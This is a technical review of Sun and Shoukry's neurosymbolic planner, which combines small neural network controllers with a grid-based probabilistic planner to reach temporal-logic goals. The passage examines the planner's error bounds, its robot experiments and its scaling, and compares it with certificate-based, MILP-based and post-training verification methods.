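A more careful proof would allow wider cells. Dropping $Z$ gains a factor of 3. No state in this one-dimensional cell is more than half a width from the centre, which gains a factor of 2. The values being averaged lie between 0 and 1, so only the area on one side of the shifted curve counts, which gains another factor of 2. Together these raise the limit on cell width to about $0.14\,\sigma$, or 14 mm for the same noise. At that width the state term alone is still 1, without the errors from the network and the partition. To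 establish a success probability of 0.95, the total error can't exceed 0.05, which requires cells at least 20 times narrower than this limit. For a robot with three state variables and one command, making the whole bound ten times smaller by refinement takes ten million times as many pairs of cells and partitions.

The error bound gets worse as the robot becomes more predictable. When the bell curve is narrow, a small shift moves almost all of its probability elsewhere, and *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* points out that the bound grows to infinity as the noise vanishes. In Sun and Shoukry's framework, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian process, so if more data about the robot lowers $\sigma$, the guarantee gets weaker. Sun and Shoukry cite Theorem V.2 in support of their collision-free simulations, but the equations they give for the simulated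 robot contain no noise. If the simulations had no noise, the constants $\Lambda_i$ and $B_i$ would not exist and the theorem would not apply.

This weakness is common to the whole family of bounds. The survey says its version may be "quite conservative", and *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) still uses a bound built from the horizon, the cell size, a Lipschitz constant and a volume. The survey also describes a bound on the distance between trajectories, which does not become very large when the noise is small but requires a stable system, in which two runs under the same commands draw closer together. A wheeled robot is not stable in this sense, because if it starts a metre further left and receives the same commands, it stays a metre further left.

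The theorems show that the method converges as the grids are refined, but they don't usefully quantify the risk of any run in the papers.

### What the model and the map must get right

Even a tight bound would depend on the Gaussian process. Sun and Shoukry concede in the 2024 version that their analysis relies on an "implicit assumption" that the learned model error is correct. In the one-dimensional example, the learned correction is $-0.375$ with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the true correction is 0.125, one standard deviation away. The robot, starting from the centre of the cell under the central controller, then hits the obstacle with probability 0.477 rather than the 0.157 the planner computed. This error would recur each time the robot returned to the cell, but the symbolic model treats the uncertainty as fresh noise at every step. It therefore overestimates the chance that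 a second attempt will succeed if the first failed for a systematic reason.

The proof also requires every cell to lie wholly inside or wholly outside each obstacle and goal. It replaces a sum over labelled cells with an integral over states, and the two are equal only if all the states in a cell share its label. A grid laid in advance can't ensure this. If the obstacle in the example began at 2.9, the cell $[2,3]$ would be part goal and part obstacle. Labelling it as goal would count collisions there as successes, and the probability of such a collision is about 0.05 from the centre of the starting cell under the central controller. Labelling it as an obstacle would be safe but would leave the robot with no goal.

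Engineers can adjust the grid once they have the map, but this creates new cells and may require new networks. They can also bound the probability of success instead of computing a single value. *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (2019) computes a lower and an upper bound, and corrects the upper one when the grid doesn't follow the edges of the regions. The lower bound is usually the one that matters for choosing a controller.

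Time is also discrete, so the formula refers only to the robot's state at each step, and the simulated robot travels 30 cm between steps. A trajectory can satisfy "never touch an obstacle" at all 35 steps and still hit a corner between steps, unless the engineer enlarges the obstacles to prevent this.

The requirement that the controller be piecewise affine is mild by comparison. Every ReLU network meets it, though Sun and Shoukry acknowledge that networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh or the sigmoid don't.

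### What the neural networks add

The affine controller at the centre of a partition is also piecewise affine and belongs to that partition, so it meets the theorem's condition without any training. It gets a better bound because it matches the symbolic model's controller exactly, which removes the $\eta_{\mathcal P}$ term. The theorem does not depend on the quality of the training, so a network with random hidden layers would also meet its condition, provided the projection succeeded.

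Sun and Shoukry say they use neural networks as low-level controllers because networks can handle complex nonlinear dynamics. They add that small local networks, each with few linear regions, combine into a planner with many regions that can implement complex functions. Another reason is that a network can be trained, through its reward, to save energy or imitate an expert within its partition.

The argument from nonlinear dynamics is the weakest of these. The planner represents the robot's motion with transition probabilities, which it computes using the central affine controllers. A library of affine controllers, one for each partition, would also form a complicated piecewise affine planner. The reduction in cost is a real advantage, at least on a coarse grid. In the one-dimensional example, controllers in $\mathcal P_1$ can give any command from 1.0 to 2.5 at the right-hand edge of the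 cell, so a network has plenty to optimise. But the guarantee requires narrow partitions, and the narrower they are, the less a network can differ from the affine controller at the centre. Neither version of the paper reports a direct comparison with those affine controllers, which would show how much the training helps.

### What changed between 2022 and 2024

The theorems, the corollary and their proofs are essentially the same in both versions. The descriptions around them became more exact:

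| | 2022 preprint | 2024 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Missions named in the abstract | LTL | bounded LTL and co-safe LTL |
| What the abstract lists as unavailable in training, besides workspace and formula | the robot's "dynamic constraints" | errors in the robot's dynamical models |
| Problem statement | reach probability $p$ and minimise a cost | reach probability $p$ |
| Final section | conclusion only | conclusion, limitations and tradeoffs |

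These changes left the method's scope the same. The preprint already handled only the two fragments of LTL, and Sun and Shoukry already assumed a nominal simulator during training, so the robot was never wholly unknown. Removing the cost from the problem statement was also a correction, since no theorem in either version shows that the planner minimises it. However, the formal problem no longer includes the one thing that training a network clearly improves.

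In the new limitations section, Sun and Shoukry attribute several weaknesses to the grid-based methods that their framework extends. They write that the framework handles only fragments of LTL because the optimality analysis assumes a finite horizon, and that dividing up the state and controller spaces scales badly to high dimensions. They suggest borrowing from work on infinite-horizon control, and building the weight projection into planners that sample the state space without a grid. They also say that the grid sizes need careful tuning. In the 2024 conclusion they still claim, as they did in the preprint, that the planners are provably correct and remove the need for online monitoring or verification after training. That claim is too strong because nobody has computed $\varepsilon$ for a real task, so an engineer who removed the monitor would be relying on the experiments.

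Tasks are "unseen" only during training. The planner has a task's full description before it acts, and it solves a new optimal control problem to build the activation map. Sun and Shoukry admit that these computations "weaken the notion" of generalisation to unseen tasks.

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent typically has to work out a new task from limited experience in it. In Sun and Shoukry's method, the engineer supplies a map, a formula and a corrected model of the robot, and a conventional planner computes the plan using reusable low-level controllers from training. The guarantee can cover every new task, including ones that look nothing like the training examples, because the planner computes a new probability of success for each task. If the map is wrong or out of date, that probability applies to a different task from the one the robot faces.

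## The experiments of 2022 and 2024, and other approaches up to 2026

Sun and Shoukry tested the planner in four studies, two on a simulated robot and two on the PiCar, the small vehicle from their 2021 experiment. They also measured how computing time grows with the size of the grid. The preprint already included the four studies, and the journal version adds another test workspace, a count of successful runs and a set of patrol missions.

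### A simulated robot in familiar and new workspaces

The simulated robot has three state variables, two for its position and one for its heading. It drives at a constant 0.3 m/s and changes its heading once a second. Sun and Shoukry divided the headings into 8 intervals and the controllers into 240 partitions. Each heading interval spans 45 degrees, so two robots that start in the same cell can move up to 23 cm further apart in a single step. The symbolic model does not account for this difference.

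In the first study, Sun and Shoukry compared the planner with imitation learning on one reach-avoid task that was known before training. The training examples came from a model predictive controller, which repeatedly optimises the next few moves. They trained ordinary networks of many sizes on these examples and picked the best performers, the largest of which had three layers of 128 neurons. They also trained a library of local networks and used the same examples to shortlist partitions. They then found starting states from which the imitating networks drove the robot into an obstacle. From the same states, the planner brought the robot safely to the goal.

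As in the similar test of 2021, the comparison includes no failure rate for either method. The planner also had a map and a model of the robot, while the networks trained by imitation had only examples. Sun and Shoukry write that their framework was capable of "always achieving the mission goals", but the few trajectories they plot are not enough to show this.

The second study tests an incomplete library in new workspaces. Sun and Shoukry trained 658 local networks, each with one hidden layer of six neurons, for a single workspace. They trained each network for 800 episodes and projected its weights once at the end. This took 2,368 seconds in total, or 3.6 seconds per network.

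In one of the new workspaces, the robot's path was 35 steps long and used 28 networks that were not in the library. The robot copied the nearest available networks and fine-tuned them for 80 episodes each, which took 10.5 seconds in total, or about 0.4 seconds per network. This is well within the robot's one-second time step. Training the same 28 networks from scratch would have taken about 100 seconds. The 10.5 seconds excludes computing the activation map, which has to be done first. A 35-step path uses at most 35 networks, so at least four in five were missing from the library, even though this workspace had obstacles similar to those in training. The library was therefore useful here mainly as a source of starting weights.

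Five of the new workspaces resembled the training workspace. For the journal version, Sun and Shoukry added a sixth whose obstacles clearly differed in number and arrangement, and plotted paths from three starting points. Every path they show in the six workspaces reaches the goal without a collision. They didn't run the copied networks without fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show how much the fine-tuning contributed.

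### The PiCar and the comparison with PEARL

The car's networks were trained only in a simulator, which used a simple bicycle model with rear-wheel drive. Data from the real car was used only to fit the Gaussian process that corrects this model.

In the third study, the car drove one loop of a course, and then Sun and Shoukry removed part of an obstacle. The planner updated its model, reran the dynamic programming in 0.47 seconds and found a better route for the second loop. Sun and Shoukry conclude that the planner can handle changes about twice a second.

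Removing an obstacle is easier to handle than adding one, because the old route stays safe while the planner searches for a better one. If an obstacle appeared, a robot moving at 0.3 m/s would travel another 14 cm before the new plan was ready. The system would also have to detect the obstacle, and Sun and Shoukry leave perception through onboard sensors to future research.

The fourth study compares the planner with PEARL, a meta-reinforcement learning algorithm from 2019, on tasks that require a different kind of route from the training tasks. Two routes between the same points belong to the same homotopy class if one can be bent gradually into the other without crossing an obstacle. A route that passes a pillar on the left is therefore in a different class from one that passes it on the right. An algorithm that improves a controller in small steps can have difficulty getting from one class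 to the other, because the routes in between run into the pillar and score badly. Sun and Shoukry cite a 2021 paper by Cao, Kwon and Sadigh as evidence that existing meta-reinforcement learning algorithms have this limitation.

The four training workspaces differed only in the position of two obstacles along one axis. Three new workspaces required routes from another homotopy class. PEARL uses an encoder network to condense its experience of a task into five numbers. A second network steers the robot based on these numbers and the robot's state. To adapt to a new task, PEARL collects trajectories and updates the numbers. Two trajectories were enough for a safe route in one of the training workspaces, but in each of the three new ones the route was still unsafe after 100. With Sun and Shoukry's planner, which again fine-tuned missing networks, the PiCar reached the goal safely in that training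 workspace and in all three new ones.

The planner received the new map, so it could directly compare the routes on either side of an obstacle, while PEARL could learn only from its trajectories. The workspaces were also of a kind already known to be hard for meta-reinforcement learning. The study shows a practical benefit of having a map, since the planner needed no trial runs in the new workspace, while any of PEARL's 100 trial runs could have ended in a collision. But a conventional planner with the same map would have been a more informative comparison.

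### Computing time and grid size

The preprint's first scaling test varies the number of cells and partitions. These are four of its nine cases:

| Cells | Controller partitions | Building the symbolic model | Choosing partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.1 s | 21.8 s |
| 1,000 | 900 | 13.3 s | 193.2 s |
| 4,096 | 100 | 145.6 s | 383.8 s |
| 4,096 | 900 | 164.6 s | 3,444.4 s |

With about four times as many cells, both steps take 12 to 18 times as long, so their time grows roughly with the square of the number of cells, as in the 2021 timings. The number of partitions hardly affects the first step, because Sun and Shoukry computed transitions for only 25 shortlisted partitions per cell. But the second step takes nine times as long with nine times as many partitions, perhaps because the recursion still looped over all of them. If so, restricting the loop to the shortlist would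 save most of that time.

The largest case takes an hour in total. The car replans in 0.47 seconds, while the second step takes 46 times as long even in the smallest case, so the car presumably used a coarser grid or a shorter horizon. Sun and Shoukry don't report the car's grid or horizon, so its fast replanning is not evidence that the method can replan quickly on a fine grid.

In the journal version, the average training time per network falls from 2.6 seconds with 1,000 cells to 0.9 seconds with 4,096. Sun and Shoukry suggest that a network for a smaller cell can be simpler. The total training time still rises with the number of cells. At 0.9 seconds per network, a complete library for 4,096 cells and 900 partitions would take about 39 days on one processor, though many processors could share the work.

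Sun and Shoukry also tested whether finer grids make the robot more successful. They trained the networks without noise, then added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.75 to each state variable when building the symbolic model. From 50 random starting states, they counted how often the robot avoided the obstacles and reached a goal. The success rate rose as the grids became finer, as the theorems predict. This is the only test in either version that measures a success rate, and 50 runs are too few to establish high reliability. Even 50 successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 6%.

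The preprint's second scaling test varies the number of state variables:

| State variables | Cells | Cells per axis | Building the symbolic model | Choosing partitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 324 | 18 | 2.1 s | 1.8 s |
| 4 | 1,296 | 6 | 9.4 s | 10.4 s |
| 6 | 4,096 | 4 | 70.3 s | 62.9 s |
| 8 | 16,384 | about 3.4 on average | 311.2 s | 158.4 s |
| 10 | 59,049 | 3 | 1,581.9 s | 441.7 s |

The ten-dimensional case takes 34 minutes, and Sun and Shoukry conclude that the algorithm can handle a high-dimensional system in a reasonable time. But the grid becomes much coarser as the number of dimensions grows. With three cells per axis, each cell is a third as wide as the whole state space, which leaves little room to plan a route around obstacles. Keeping 18 cells per axis in ten dimensions would require 3.6 trillion cells.

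The system in this test is also very simple. Its equation is

$$x^{(t+1)} = x^{(t)} + B\,u^{(t)},$$

where $u$ contains two commands. Each step can move the state only along the two columns of $B$. So without noise, every state the system can reach from a given start lies in one plane, even when the system has ten variables. The algorithm doesn't exploit this simplicity, so the timings are a fair measure of what it costs to process a grid of that size. They are no evidence that the planner could control a machine with ten variables that move independently, such as a robot arm.

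### Patrol missions with a deadline

Every mission that the preprint specifies for its experiments is a reach-avoid task, which hardly uses the planner's memory. The patrols in the journal version test temporal logic better. The networks trained in an empty workspace, and the planner then received a map with five obstacles and four goals. The robot had to visit two, three or four of the goals "infinitely often" without hitting an obstacle.

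The framework can't handle endless missions, so Sun and Shoukry used a bounded formula and lengthened its horizon until the planner found a solution, which covers only a limited number of steps. The time to build the symbolic model didn't depend on the mission, but choosing partitions took longer for the more complex patrols because they needed longer horizons. The automaton probably grows too, since recording which goals the robot has visited, in any order, takes 4 states for two goals and 16 for four.

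A robot could repeat a finite plan, but the risk would accumulate. If each round succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance of completing 100 rounds is 37%. Under Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, a robot whose collision risk never falls below some fixed positive level will almost certainly collide eventually. An endless patrol would need a different kind of guarantee or a limit on the noise.

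### Composing controllers with stronger proofs

Two methods from 2023 also combine smaller neural controllers to carry out a mission. In *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) start with a set of trained networks, each meant to drive the robot to a particular region. In one example, a delivery drone must visit two places in order without flying over certain buildings. Their software breaks the mission into reach-avoid steps. For a candidate sequence of networks, it uses simulator data to compute the states the robot could reach, and it accepts the sequence only if every possible run from the starting area accomplishes the mission.

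In the other method, learning happens after the mission is known. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, turn the mission into a graph whose edges are reach-avoid tasks. For each edge they need, they train a controller together with a certificate, a function $V$ of the robot's state. $V$ is never negative, is at most 1 where the robot starts, and is at least $\lambda > 1$ in the unsafe region. Until the robot reaches its target, $V$ must fall on average by a minimum amount at every step.

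The chance that such a function rises from 1 to $\lambda$ is at most $1/\lambda$, so $\lambda=100$ limits the risk to 1%. The robot also can't wander forever, because $V$ would eventually have to fall below zero. Žikelić and colleagues proved a tighter bound on the risk, which matters for long missions because the risks of the separate legs add up.

| Method | Before the mission is known | Once it is known | Guarantee |
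|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Shoukry | train networks for cells and partitions | choose networks, and train any that are missing | a computed probability with an error bound, up to a deadline |
| Wang and colleagues | train a controller for each region | search for a sequence and check it | success with probability 1 |
| Žikelić and colleagues | no training | train a controller and certificate for each leg | a proved minimum probability, with no deadline |

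Wang and colleagues can guarantee success with probability 1 because they assume that disturbances never exceed a known limit. They consider guarantees of only a minimum probability impractical for safety-critical uses. With this approach, however, their search may find no plan even when a satisfactory one exists. A new destination also requires a controller that can reach it. Sun and Shoukry raise this objection to an earlier paper from Wang's group, and it is fair because their own local networks aren't tied to particular destinations. Wang and colleagues also tested their plans on ground robots to see how disturbances missing from the simulator, such as a slippery floor, affect them.

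The certificates of Žikelić and colleagues come closest to what Sun and Shoukry originally set out to provide, a controller that succeeds with at least a chosen probability. The method requires a known, Lipschitz continuous dynamics function, and each new leg of a mission requires more learning and another certificate. It suits a robot that will repeat a mission many times, whereas Sun and Shoukry's library suits one whose missions change often. Žikelić and colleagues tested their method in a simulated building with nine rooms.

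### Learning without proofs, and exact planning with learned help

Some reinforcement learning methods convert a formula into a reward machine, an automaton that issues rewards as the mission progresses. An agent with the best possible policy would satisfy the mission, but current algorithms can't guarantee finding that policy when states and commands are continuous. Other methods train agents for parts of a mission and recombine them for new formulas. According to Sun and Shoukry, some of these work only with finitely many states and commands, and others may need to train additional controllers for a new mission. Their framework avoids this training if its library is complete.

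Another approach leaves the planning to an exact solver. Engineers can write a mission as a mixed-integer linear program, which has linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. These variables can represent choices such as which side of an obstacle to pass. Solving such programs can take too long for real-time use, so Cai, Huang and colleagues (2025) use learning to speed it up in *Neuro-Symbolic Acceleration of MILP Motion Planning with Temporal Logic and Chance Constraints*. Their missions can include chance constraints, which limit the probability of an event such as a collision. If the solver still checks every constraint, bad output from the learned part wastes time but doesn't make the plan unsafe.

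Software can also check a finished plan, whatever produced it. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, 2026) describes a system that converts a robot's plan into waypoints, checks them against a constraint and replans if it finds a violation. The constraint is "mined", which in this field usually means that software extracts it from examples instead of an engineer writing it. The system is demonstrated in Gazebo, a robot simulator. Checking waypoints covers only the plan, and a real robot can still drift off course between waypoints. Sun and Shoukry's method includes the robot's uncertain motion in the probability it computes.

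### Verification after training

Despite the claim that the planners need no verification after training, Shoukry's own group has been making such verification faster. Wael Fatnassi, a co-author of the 2021 conference paper whose dissertation Shoukry supervised, describes a tool called BERN-NN in *Formal Verification of AI-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Polynomial Approximations*. The tool uses polynomials to bound a network's outputs and runs on graphics processors. In his experiments, its bounds were several orders of magnitude tighter than those of leading verification tools. A successor, BERN-NN-IBF, uses less memory and gives even tighter bounds.

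Verifying neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The group has therefore also looked for networks whose structure makes them easy to verify. In a project poster on CPS-VO from April 2024, the same month the journal version appeared, Shoukry reports verifying networks with millions of parameters in a few seconds.

To prove that a robot will accomplish its mission, a verifier has to follow the robot's motion from step to step as well as compute limits on the network's output. Sun and Shoukry's local networks should be unusually easy to include in such a proof because they have few linear regions. A network with three inputs and one hidden layer of six neurons has at most 42. Once the activation map has selected the networks for a task, a verifier could examine only those networks, using their actual weights and the states the robot can reach. This could give a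 much tighter limit on the risk than the general error bound, although it would still depend on the learned model of the robot.
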